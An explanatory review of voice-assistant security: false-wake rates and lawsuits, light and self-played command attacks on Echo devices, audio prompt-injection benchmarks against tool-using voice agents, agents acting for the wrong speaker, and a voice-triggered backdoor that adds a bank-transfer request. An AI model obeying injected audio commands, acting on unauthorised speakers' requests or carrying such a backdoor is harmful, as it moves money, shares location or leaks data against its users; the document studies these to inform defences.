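The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (March 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit against Amazon over Alexa recordings, includes figures from real customers. The plaintiffs cited evidence of hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's launch, an average of one to three per device per month. Judge Robert Lasnik also wrote that about 1% of recordings came from false wakes.

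According to the ruling, an Alexa device checks whether it has heard the wake word about 2.4 million times a month, or nearly once a second, and gets it wrong about once in a million checks. That works out at 2.4 false wakes a month, within the range above. The 1% figure fits as well, since a device with one to three false wakes a month would have to make 100 to 300 recordings, or about three to ten a day. Even at this error rate, the detector makes so many checks that most owners will eventually experience a false wake. The ruling says Amazon avoided publicly calling false wakes "very rare" for this reason.

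| Source | Sound | What counted | False activations per speaker per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | 21 hours of audiobooks | Echo started recording | About 18 |
| Dubois and colleagues, preliminary | 125 hours of television | Device woke | 1.5 to 19 |
| Dubois and colleagues, final | 134 hours of television, played twice | Light came on; each scene counted once | Up to 9.7, averaged over all series |
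| Schönherr and colleagues | 13 days of television, news, reading and dinner parties, played twice | Light came on, then again on replay | 0.7 (Siri) to 15 (Cortana) |
| US District Court for the Western District of Washington | Ordinary use of Alexa devices | Method not given | About 0.03 to 0.1 |

The first four rates are per 24 hours of almost continuous speech, so they can't be compared directly with the last one. If an Echo that uses the wake word "Alexa" is close to a television that is on for four hours a day, it would have about 31 false wakes a month at the rate Schönherr and colleagues measured for television. That is still roughly ten times the top of the court's range. Many Echo devices are in quieter rooms or farther from a television, and Amazon may have improved its detector since 2020. Amazon's data might also leave out activations that its servers rejected, which were about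 half of the total in Schönherr and colleagues' tests.

For an ordinary Alexa household, a few false wakes a month is probably a better estimate than several a day. That estimate comes from litigation evidence, though, and nobody has published the underlying data. At this stage of a case, the judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the people suing, so the ruling doesn't establish the rate as fact. The rate is also an average over very different homes. Judge Lasnik noted that, based on Amazon's own description of how false wakes happen, one would expect them daily in a home where somebody is called Alexa or drives a Lexus.

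Mitev and colleagues came close to independently measuring the rate of false activations. They monitored an Echo Dot, a Google Home and a HomePod in three homes, for 52 days in total, and logged every time a device's light came on. But they used the data to test a device that detects audio uploads from network traffic, and didn't report how many of the activations were mistakes.

No public playback study seems to cover speakers sold in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is the Samsung data described earlier, in which 36% of the interactions Saraswat and colleagues used were unintentional. That isn't a false activation rate, because the researchers assembled the data to test a classifier and did not present it as a representative sample of what customers said. The older studies tested only the wake word, so they don't measure how often a newer assistant mistakes conversation for a follow-up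 request, which doesn't need a wake word.

### Accidents and stunts

After a false wake, an assistant acts only if it also finds a request in what it hears next. This happened in 2018 to a family in Portland, Oregon, whose Echo recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. As Siegert recounts, Amazon explained that the device had reacted to a background word that sounded like its wake word. Amazon said that Alexa then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message, asked aloud who should receive it, mistook another part for a contact's name, asked for confirmation, and mistook further talk for "right".

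Amazon described this as an unlikely chain of events, and it probably was. But the errors were not independent, because the same conversation continued after every question and the assistant could mistake more of it for an answer. Spoken confirmation only helps if the assistant can tell an answer from other speech in the room, and it didn't protect this family, who apparently didn't hear the question.

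Broadcasts have caused a different kind of accident. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated on air the words of a child who had ordered a doll's house through Alexa. Viewers complained that their Echo devices had tried to order one too. The presenter did not intend to give a command, but the devices could not reliably distinguish a quotation from an order.

Three months later, Burger King did the same thing deliberately. In a television advertisement, an actor asked Google's assistant about the Whopper burger so that Google Home speakers in viewers' homes would read out a description. Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement within hours. The publicity stunt was technically an over-the-air attack on a large number of homes, though most owners suffered nothing worse than an unwanted answer. It worked with an ordinary voice, without ultrasound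 or altered audio, because the speakers accepted the wake word from anyone.

A similar problem spoiled a demonstration of Meta's smart glasses in September 2025. A chef on stage asked the glasses' assistant for help with a recipe, and it failed to respond properly. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later explained that the spoken command had started the assistant on every pair of the glasses in the building, which overloaded the server. The incident was accidental and embarrassing rather than dangerous, but it shows that a recent product could still respond to a command from someone other than its wearer.

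Of these four incidents, only the one in Portland began with a false activation in the playback studies' sense. In the San Diego, Burger King and Meta cases, somebody said the real wake word, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented them.

### Lawsuits over recordings

The best-documented consequence of false activations is that companies recorded people who had not meant to speak to them. Mitev and colleagues cite news reports that Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook had used contractors to check transcriptions. Contractors told reporters they had heard drug deals, domestic violence and private conversations, and many of the recordings came from false activations. Several companies paused their programmes after the reports appeared in 2019.

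In October 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement of a customer lawsuit that began in July 2019 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). The customers alleged that Google Assistant had recorded them when nobody had said the wake word or pressed a button, and that unauthorised contractors had received some of the recordings. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Device buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people who claim Google recorded them by mistake can expect about $2 to $10.

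Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) adds that users objected to advertisements they received after such recordings. It also reports that Apple reached a similar settlement for $95 million in December 2024.

These sums are a poor measure of how often the devices made mistakes. Google denied wrongdoing and settled before a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Buyers could claim money without showing that their device had ever recorded them by accident. In 2022, the judge refused to let the case proceed on behalf of everyone Google had recorded by mistake, although the settlement later included such a group.

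In the Amazon case, Judge Lasnik dismissed the consumer protection claim in March 2026, partly because Amazon had told customers that false wakes could happen. He allowed wiretapping claims over false wakes to continue for three people who lived with an Alexa device that somebody else had registered, and so had not personally accepted Amazon's terms. For one of them, Lorlie Tesoriero, he limited the claim under Washington state law to recordings made before the lawsuit, reasoning that she knew about false wakes once she had sued over them and had chosen to go on living with the device. He did not limit her federal claim in this way.

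All these cases concern privacy. The customers complained about what the companies had recorded, kept or shared, and not about purchases or unlocked doors.

### Criminal use

None of the incidents above was a crime committed with a hidden command. Dubois and colleagues warn that the maker of a television commercial or online video could use sounds resembling a wake word to activate people's speakers without their suspecting it, but they give no example of anyone doing so. Researchers carried out the ultrasonic and adversarial attacks described earlier, mostly on their own devices.

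A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because the victim of an inaudible command may notice nothing at the time. A victim who later finds a strange message or order would have trouble telling an attack from an accident, and could easily blame an accidental activation if they know that assistants sometimes wake by mistake. A shop would see a normal order from the right account.

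The recording might settle the question, but few owners are likely to look for it. Schönherr and colleagues cite a survey of 116 smart speaker users in which almost half did not know that the company stored their recordings. When Dubois and colleagues ran their tests, owners of the HomePod and the Invoke could not see what the companies had stored. Amazon and Google let customers review their recordings, but customers can also choose to have them deleted automatically after as little as three months.

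A lack of public reports is only weak evidence that a few carefully chosen victims haven't been attacked, but it is much stronger evidence against a campaign targeting thousands of homes. Suppose that one attack in 1,000 leads to a public report, and that the reports are independent. The chance of seeing no reports after n attacks is then 0.999^n, which is about 61% after 500 attacks and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

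Another reason to think that such crimes are uncommon is that most of the laboratory attacks need equipment near the victim, a clear path for the sound and some knowledge of the device, while a criminal can send fraudulent emails to thousands of people from anywhere. This argument becomes weaker as assistants gain access to more money, accounts and locks, because a successful command is then worth more to a criminal.

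## Demonstrations on real devices that control money, doors and cars

Most experiments with injected commands stop once the assistant has transcribed the words correctly. Two research teams also examined what a command could do through the accounts and appliances that owners link to their assistants. One team delivered commands with light, and the other made an Amazon Echo play commands to itself.

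### Commands carried by light

The microphones in phones and smart speakers contain a thin membrane that moves when sound reaches it and a chip that turns the movement into an electrical signal. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) found that shining light on such a microphone also produces a signal. If the light's brightness follows the waveform of a recorded command, the microphone's output resembles its response to a spoken command, and the assistant processes it as speech.

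The researchers tested seventeen devices: smart speakers, phones, a tablet, a camera, a thermostat and a television streaming box. They used four commands, including one to order a product and one to open a garage door. A device counted as vulnerable only if it recognised every command correctly three times in a row, a much stricter test than the two successes in 30 plays that Devil's Whisper required. All seventeen were vulnerable at about 30 centimetres.

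The attack worked on a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, with a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's. That was the length of the longest corridor the team could use, so the real limit may be higher. A stronger beam reached most of the other smart speakers from 50 metres, the full length of the corridor used for that test, but phones from only 5 to 10 metres. The attack stopped working quite suddenly as the distance grew. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

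In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill, 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window on a windy night. Closed windows had stopped the ultrasonic attack by Roy and colleagues. However, anything opaque blocks light, so a speaker behind a curtain or away from the window would be out of reach. Phones are also hard to target because people move them around.

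Every device had several microphones, and the narrow beam usually hit only one. A voice in the room would reach them all, so a maker could detect the attack by comparing the microphones' signals. Sugawara and colleagues suggested this defence but didn't test it, and they warned that a wider beam might cover all the microphones.

### What the linked accounts allowed

The paper describes its lock and car tests in terms of voice commands and doesn't state that light delivered them. It therefore provides separate evidence that light can deliver a command and that a spoken command can operate the lock or car. Combining these findings is reasonable because the assistant handles both kinds of input in the same way, but the paper gives no success rate for the whole attack.

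Some garage doors opened without any further check. Front-door locks usually required a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong codes before the owner had to use the phone app. Google Assistant left the check to the maker of the connected device, and one popular smart lock set no limit on wrong guesses, so Sugawara and colleagues opened it by trying codes until one worked. Even with a limit, anyone within earshot can learn a spoken PIN, and an owner who uses the same PIN for several actions has to say it more often.

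The strength of the checks didn't match the possible harm. Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases by voices they didn't recognise, but let those voices unlock doors. The researchers suspect the companies blocked the purchases only because they wouldn't know whose account to charge. Voice recognition was also off by default on smart speakers. Phones and tablets had it on by default, but for each of the four the team tested, one of 18 ready-made synthetic voices was close enough to the owner's to pass.

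The team also linked two makes of car to Google Assistant. An unofficial service for a Tesla Model S let them find the car, unlock its doors and boot, and control its charging and heating without a PIN, but they couldn't start it unless the key was nearby. Ford's own service required a PIN but didn't limit wrong guesses. The researchers unlocked a Ford and started its engine, but the engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park".

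The paper's abstract overstates the Tesla result by saying that an attacker could "unlock and start" vehicles, giving Tesla and Ford as examples. A thief could have stolen the contents of either car but not driven it away, because the final safeguard in both didn't depend on speech.

An owner might notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lights or its spoken reply. An attacker could turn the volume down first to hide the reply. Invisible light, which would hide the spot, also worked, though the team tested it only at close range. On the project's website, Sugawara and colleagues said they had seen no sign of malicious use. All the devices tested date from 2019 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models respond to light.

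### A speaker that acts on its own output

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an attacker could do without any equipment aimed at the victim, because an Echo Dot would carry out a command in a recording it was playing through its own loudspeaker.

An attacker could get the recording onto the device in two ways. A malicious skill could play an internet radio station that the attacker controlled. This might reach many homes at once, but each victim had to open the skill. Skill squatting is one way to get them to do so. Or somebody who was briefly in the room could pair a phone with the Echo by Bluetooth and reconnect days later. In three volunteers' homes, the researchers reconnected and gave commands from outside the building.

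The commands were ordinary synthetic speech. The researchers also tried adversarial audio made with the Devil's Whisper software, but no batch of altered recordings produced a completed command more than 2% of the time. Even with clear speech, the Echo turned its own volume down after the wake word, which could make the rest of the command too quiet to recognise, a problem NUIT also had. A second flaw, exploitable only over Bluetooth, prevented this and roughly doubled the success rate. The paper's headline success rate of 99% applies when the attacker uses this flaw and the Echo has objects close around it. In other positions, the average was above 50%.

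The researchers then tried actions with real consequences, using their own accounts and the Bluetooth flaw.

| Action | Successful attempts | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? | Could the owner notice or undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes | Obvious to anyone in the room; easy to reverse |
| Calling a phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes | A green light shows during the call; nobody can undo what the caller overhears |
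| Buying from Amazon | 5 of 5 | Yes | Amazon sends an email, and the owner can cancel |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes | Reversible once the owner spots the change |

These are small samples. An attack that works only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five of five trials. One of the five purchases was for the wrong product. Esposito and colleagues say an attacker could possibly unlock a front door, but the only appliances they tested were lights.

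Confirmation questions didn't stop the attack, because the attacker could add a "yes" to the recording. The question and answer used the same open channel as the original command, so the device couldn't use the answer to verify who was speaking. Sugawara and colleagues had suggested asking a simple question that changes each time. A prepared "yes" would then fail, although an attacker who could hear the question might still answer it.

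### Who noticed

The weakness of this attack is that people can hear it. In the three homes, everyone in the same room heard the command, and so did most people in the next room, even through a closed door. Nobody further away heard it. A real attacker would probably wait until the owners were out or asleep.

A third flaw made the attack harder to recognise. A skill normally closes if the user says nothing for eight seconds, but Esposito and colleagues found a way to keep one open and silent for more than an hour. They used this flaw for voice masquerading, with the skill posing as Alexa. The skill captured all 41 of the volunteers' requests and fetched real answers, so the conversation seemed mostly normal.

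All six volunteers noticed the slow replies and blamed a bug. Only one restarted the device, after seeing its light blink. The volunteers may have been unusually tolerant because they knew the Echo belonged to the researchers and thought they were in a usability test. In a separate survey of 18 Echo owners, only 27% knew that a green light meant a call was in progress, so many people might miss the one sign that somebody was listening.

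### Amazon's response

The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021. According to *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, 2023), Amazon released fixes about a year later for the radio-station attack and for the flaw that kept a silent skill open. Neither exploit now works as the researchers demonstrated it. Amazon told Threatpost that it also monitors published skills for suspicious silences. Neither account mentions a fix for the Bluetooth route, and Esposito calls the fixes partial.

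Amazon rated the flaw as medium severity, while the US standards agency NIST gave it 9.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the third- and fourth-generation Echo Dot as affected. A score of 9.8 normally means that someone can attack over a network without the victim doing anything. That seems too high, since the remote attack required the victim to open a skill and the Bluetooth attack required someone to come close to the device. But a medium rating is hard to justify, because the flaw let strangers place calls through a device in the victim's home.

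### What makes a wrong action serious

The same injected command could turn off a lamp or unlock a door, depending on what the owner has connected. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) provides a scale for rating such consequences, based on a study of prompt injection against Google's Gemini assistants. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions in this study arrived as text in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, so it doesn't measure how easily attacks through sound would succeed, but its scale applies equally well to voice.

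Each attack is rated for money, disruption, safety and privacy, and its overall rating is the highest of the four. A loss below $100 is minor, and one above $10,000 is critical. The disruption rating depends on how much effort it takes to undo the action. Turning on a boiler is moderate, but opening a window is severe because a burglar could climb in. Recording somebody live is critical.

By this standard, a $50 order placed through an Echo would be minor, while a secret call that let a stranger listen to the room would be critical. The phone call was therefore probably the most serious action that Esposito and colleagues completed, even though purchases sound more alarming.

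Assistants can also spend larger sums than before. Mehrotra (July 2026) reported in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* that Amazon was adding a wallet to Alexa+ for instant voice checkout on bookings. An unwanted $3,000 holiday, of the kind Wilmot says Echo owners can book, would count as severe unless the owner could cancel it.

The scale does not account for whether the owner notices an action in time to cancel it. An email about an unwanted order lets the owner cancel it before delivery. An unlocked door gives no such warning, and the damage may be done within minutes. The same action can therefore be serious in an empty house but trivial when someone is home to notice it.

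Actions can also be more harmful in combination. Turning down the volume does no harm by itself, but it makes the owner less likely to hear the reply to the next command. An impostor skill that persuades someone to say a PIN could expose everything the PIN protects. A scale that rates each attack by its worst single effect will tend to miss these combined effects. But attacks with more steps are less likely to succeed. If three steps each have an independent 90% chance of working, all three will work only about 73% of the time.

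The attacks also differ in how long their effects last. A light stays off until somebody turns it on, but a paired phone gives the attacker a way back in. One group of attacks by Nassi and colleagues planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which carries over into later conversations. An owner who cancels an unwanted order may never think to check what the assistant has stored.

Nassi and colleagues also opened windows and switched on a boiler in a home, again using their own accounts. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Google then added measures including more confirmations for sensitive actions, and the researchers estimated that such defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. These ratings are expert judgements based on a scoring table, not measurements of how often attacks succeeded before and after the changes.

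### Estimating accidental actions

An assistant can also take a wrong action when nobody is attacking it. A rough estimate of how often this happens needs three factors:

wrong actions a year = false activations a year × share followed by speech that the assistant takes as a request × share of those requests carried out without a check

For the first factor, Dubois and colleagues give a preliminary range of 1.5 to 19 false activations a day, or about 550 to 6,900 a year. Nobody has published a good measurement of the other two. Suppose one false activation in 50 leads to an apparent request, and the assistant carries out one in 20 of those without a check. Then one false activation in 1,000 would lead to a wrong action, or roughly 0.5 to 7 wrong actions a year.

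| Source of the activation rate | False activations a year (measured or reported) | Wrong actions a year (assuming 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, preliminary, lowest device | About 550 | About 0.5 |
| Dubois and colleagues, preliminary, highest device | About 6,900 | About 7 |
| Dubois and colleagues, final, highest device | About 3,500 | About 3.5 |
| US court ruling on Alexa, ordinary use | 12 to 36 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

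The first three rows assume a television playing day and night, so the rate in the court ruling is more realistic for most homes. At that rate, one device would take a wrong action every 28 to 83 years, but a million devices would take 12,000 to 36,000 a year. Most of these would presumably be harmless, such as playing an unwanted song.

The assumed 1 in 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It probably also varies between homes, since constant conversation causes more false activations and provides more speech to mistake for a request. A check may also fail, as it did for the family in Portland.

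Deliberate attacks require a separate calculation from accidents because an attacker chooses the most valuable action available and can keep trying until it works. In an accident, the request is whatever the assistant happens to extract from the conversation.

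## Sandbox tests of voice agents that use tools

Researchers usually test voice agents in a sandbox, with simulated tools in place of a real calendar or bank account, to see whether they will obey an attacker. This lets researchers run thousands of attempts, whereas Esposito and colleagues, who used real accounts on an Echo, reported at most 15 attempts per action.

### How speech becomes an act

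An older assistant ignores stray speech unless it resembles something on its list of intents. An audio-language model has no such list and responds to the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the sound as one long input. Nothing in that input reliably separates speech the model should obey from speech it should only transcribe or describe. If a user asks for a summary of a meeting and someone in the recording gives an order, the model may summarise the order or carry it out.

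A voice model with tools can turn an attacker's order into a tool call that sends an email or moves money, whereas the worst a model without tools can do is give a wrong or harmful answer.

Some attackers supply a recording, such as a song, a voice message or their own audio in an online meeting, and wait for the user to give it to the assistant. They can prepare it in advance, and room noise doesn't interfere with it. Others speak or play sound near the microphone, often while the user is talking, and face the same obstacles as in the laboratory experiments, including distance, noise and people who might hear them. A success rate for supplied recordings therefore doesn't apply to sound in a room.

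### Altered recordings

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AudioHijack, a white-box attack, using supplied recordings. The researchers, who are not the Devil's Whisper team, altered short clips of speech, music or other sounds to make a model give a response they had chosen, whatever the user asked. They tested each clip with 100 user requests they hadn't used to prepare it.

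They attacked thirteen models that anyone can download, all small for language models at two to nine billion parameters. In 13,000 trials without tools, they tried to make the models ignore the audio, refuse requests, spread false information, pass on malicious links or adopt a false identity. Average success ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the behaviour, but was only 15% to 42% for SpeechGPT. That model represents sound much more coarsely than the others, which probably gave the attack less detail to exploit.

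Only three of the thirteen models could use tools. Chen and colleagues gave these three simulated tools for searching the web, downloading a file, reading a calendar and sending an email. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the right tool, in a valid format and with the details the attacker wanted. The average success rate was lowest, at 79%, for reading the calendar and then emailing its contents, and highest, at 96%, for a web search. The paper's headline range for all its tests is also 79% to 96%, so both ends of that range come from only these three models.

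In the calendar task, the attack succeeded least often on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. It worked 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models, largely because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The sandbox had no user to answer, so the test doesn't show how many people would have said no. No rule in the surrounding software required the model to ask, so a later version could stop doing it.

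The attack worked less often in longer recordings. On the smallest model, one altered passage worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering a longer passage made up most of the difference.

Chen and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they relied on computed measures of sound quality and tested no human listeners. AudioHijack scored better on those measures than older ways of altering sound, but the scores can't show whether a user would notice the changes. Most people who heard the Devil's Whisper songs noticed noise or talking.

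### What "commercial agents" meant

Chen and colleagues then attacked three commercial voice agents. The attacks caused tool misuse 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and 41% on Mistral's larger Voxtral-Small. They sent the recordings as files through the companies' programming interfaces rather than playing them aloud to a phone or smart speaker.

For each behaviour, the team used 50 recordings that had already worked on a model running on the team's own computers. The percentages therefore overstate how often an untested recording would work. They may be about right for a careful attacker, who could also test recordings on a downloaded model and discard the failures.

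Two of the three agents described as commercial were hosted versions of models that the team had already attacked locally. The third, Voxtral-Small, processes sound in the same way as Voxtral-Mini but passes it to a different, larger language model, which may be why fewer attacks worked on it. The results show that running an openly available model on a company's own servers doesn't protect it, even when the attacker hasn't seen the tool instructions. They provide little evidence about models whose makers have never released them, especially since Chen and colleagues found that the attack transferred poorly between model families.

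### Sound played while the user is talking

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker in the room who knows nothing about the model's internals and plays a command while the user is speaking. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, has 2,160 attack recordings covering eight scenarios, from controlling a home to managing money. The attacks use ten methods. Some make the command inaudible, some make it sound like noise, and others leave it audible but hard for the user to follow, for example by using a foreign language.

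The researchers tested eleven models with more than 50 simulated tools. They compared each model's responses to the user's request with and without the attack, using another model, Qwen-Max, to help judge them. On average, the attacks succeeded 27% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 69% against Gemini 3 Pro, with the other nine models in between.

The attack method made an even larger difference. Averaged over all the models, simulated ultrasonic commands succeeded 82% of the time and foreign-language commands 72%, but whispered ones only 6%. A real attacker would choose a method to suit the room, so an average over ten methods doesn't estimate their chance of success.

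The main results come from digital simulation, so they leave out loudspeakers, echoes and distance. This matters most for the ultrasonic commands, which depend on distortion in a real microphone. The accuracy of the 82% figure depends on how well the benchmark simulates that distortion.

The attacks also cut the share of ordinary user requests that the models completed from 76% to 25%. A user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has a reason to check the screen, though many would probably blame a bad connection.

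### Distance, angle and a real phone

Liu and colleagues also played the attacks through the air. With the source half a metre from the device, the average success rate was 69% from directly in front and 28% from 90 degrees to the side. Inaudible attacks weakened most with distance.

Foreign-language speech worked from further away. The researchers tried it on three additional models at two, three, four and five metres, and it succeeded in ten of the twelve combinations of model and distance. They reported only whether each combination succeeded, so the test shows that the attack can work across a room but not how often.

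In the most realistic test, 20 volunteers talked to a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, while the researchers injected commands. The volunteers didn't know when an attack would come or what form it would take. The phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and few volunteers noticed them. Commands disguised as noise often worked, but volunteers tended to hear that something was wrong. When the disguise was a dialect or something similar, they often noticed a voice but didn't understand the command.

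In one demonstration, the phone turned on live location sharing during an ordinary conversation and texted the link to the attacker. This is stronger evidence than a sandbox result because a commercial product completed a harmful action. But it is one case on one phone model, and the volunteers were all aged 20 to 40 and from the researchers' own laboratory. A child might hear high-pitched sounds that these adults missed.

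### Are better models easier to hijack?

Gemini 3 Pro was among the best models at ordinary tasks and the easiest to hijack, while Flash-Lite was the worst at ordinary tasks and the hardest to hijack. Liu and colleagues call this a "capability paradox" and suggest that better hearing makes a model more sensitive to hidden commands. Their scores for ordinary requests can be used to check this explanation.

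| Model | Ordinary requests completed, no attack | Average attack success | Attack success divided by ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.1% | 0.74 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 87.5% | 53.1% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 59.7% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.0% | 55.6% | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 79.5% | 56.4% | 0.71 |
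| MiMo-Audio | 66.5% | 44.3% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 50.5% | 0.77 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.5% | 32.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 0.64 |

The two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean that all the models fell on a straight line). Without Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite, the correlation drops to about 0.5, which is weak evidence with only nine models left.

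Much of the pattern arises because a model that fails at many ordinary spoken requests will also fail at many of the attacker's. Flash-Lite failed at 58% of ordinary requests. The last column roughly adjusts for such failures, and Flash-Lite then falls in the middle of the group. As Liu and colleagues point out, the low success rate of attacks on Flash-Lite is not a sign of good security.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash seems to contradict the paradox, since it scored best on ordinary requests but attacks on it succeeded less often than average. It resisted the most effective attack, simulated ultrasonic commands, no better than average, following 81.5% of them. It did better against sped-up or scrambled speech, but perhaps only because it had more trouble making out those commands, which would fit the hearing explanation. Gemini 3 Pro followed 66% of the scrambled commands, twice the 33% average.

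Hearing probably matters, but the benchmark can't isolate its effect, because a model could score higher on ordinary requests by improving at hearing, understanding or tool use. These models mostly followed the commands they could make out, but that doesn't show that a capable model has to be vulnerable.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested capability more directly, measuring instruction-following, reasoning and safety separately. They injected speech and other sounds into the audio given to five models, none of which had tools. Models that were better at following instructions were generally easier to mislead, while models that did better on the safety test resisted more. These trends are tentative because they rest on only five models, and no model was the most robust against every attack. GPT-4o's audio model,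 for example, was almost unaffected by speech meant to bias its answers, but was among the worst at ignoring injected instructions.

The safety result suggests that training can separate capability from obedience, and newer evidence supports this. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on short conversations between several people, with no attacker involved. When a bystander said something irrelevant while the model was answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave a fully correct answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the open model Qwen3-Omni-30B, so the more capable model was harder to distract in this test.

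Another test measured how often a model replied before anyone had spoken to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 21.5% of cases, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 in 28.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash still did better than GPT Realtime 2.1 on the benchmark as a whole, so knowing when to stay silent seems to be a largely separate skill. Developers could presumably train for it, but they can't rely on general improvements to produce it.

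### Ordinary voices and mistaken identity

Newer voice agents may also act for the wrong person even when nobody has hidden anything. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of two to seven people sharing one agent, each person with their own goals and permissions. The people spoke in synthetic voices, interrupted each other and reacted to what the agent did. In the 408 conversations that involved tools, *μ-Bench* tested four commercial models: GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live, Grok Voice 3.0 and ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0.

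In 22% to 72% of these conversations, depending on the model, the agent made at least one tool call in the wrong person's name or one that exceeded the speaker's permissions. The agent has to tell the tool who is asking, and the tool does not verify the identity it is given. In a restaurant scenario, a guest with no access to the booking system asked about the size of the party. Gemini 3.8 Live mistook the guest for someone else at the table and twice looked up the reservation under that person's name.

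A test that checks only the outcome can miss such errors, because the guest did get the right answer. GPT-Realtime-2 succeeded in 65% of the conversations when judged by outcome alone. Its success rate fell to 53% when Lin and colleagues also required every tool call to be authorised, and Seeduplex 3.0's fell from 50% to 26%.

These numbers show that recent models have trouble keeping track of who is speaking, which an agent would need to do to ignore a stranger. They aren't attack success rates, because nobody was trying to deceive the agents. Many of the wrong calls were probably as harmless as the one in the restaurant.

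Xiong and colleagues included a more direct test of requests that one person makes but only another may approve. The agent should act, refuse or check first, depending on what the second person has said. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76% of the English cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 79%. The failures include refusals of requests that the right person had approved, so not every failure means the agent obeyed the wrong person.

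An attacker can also call an agent and deceive it with a plausible story, without using any special sound. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested this by having a language model play dishonest callers to simulated agents at a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company. The callers adapted their approach during the conversation. When the agents could read customer records directly, some callers got past the identity check or obtained private data. Restricting the agents to narrow database queries stopped both, but callers could still persuade them to grant extra privileges, accept false instructions or waste resources. Models that anyone can download were more susceptible than closed ones.

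Users can't always rely on hearing what an agent has done, either. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests tool use with hesitant and self-correcting speech. Gemini Live 3.1 said nothing in 22% of the examples but still made tool calls in 86% of those, so it acted silently in roughly one example in five. The benchmark didn't involve attackers, but with a silent agent they wouldn't need to turn the volume down first, as Yan and colleagues did with a phone. A traditional cascade in the same benchmark always replied, though it took more than twice as long to finish a task.

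### A speech model with a hidden rule

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tampers with a speech model before anybody uses it, so that it works normally for most people but misbehaves when it processes one particular person's voice. Engineers call this kind of hidden rule a backdoor. Earlier audio backdoors generally needed the attacker to add or play something while the victim was using the system. This one needs no sound from the attacker, because the victim's own voice triggers it.

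The researchers compromised two models, OpenAI's Whisper-medium and the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke, each model was supposed to transcribe the words and add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. The researchers gave the transcripts to four uncompromised agents with access to a simulated bank. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

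| Compromised model | Instruction added to Dench's speech | Instruction added to other people's speech | Transfer carried out once the instruction was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93% | 1.7% | 48% (Haiku) to 82% (Opus) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77% | 3.3% | 49% (Haiku) to 95% (GPT-4o) |

The last column covers only transcripts that already contained the instruction. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives a rough overall rate of 45% to 77% for Whisper and 38% to 73% for Qwen. The figures in the paper's abstract, 96.9% for adding the instruction and up to 87.5% for carrying it out, don't match its detailed results.

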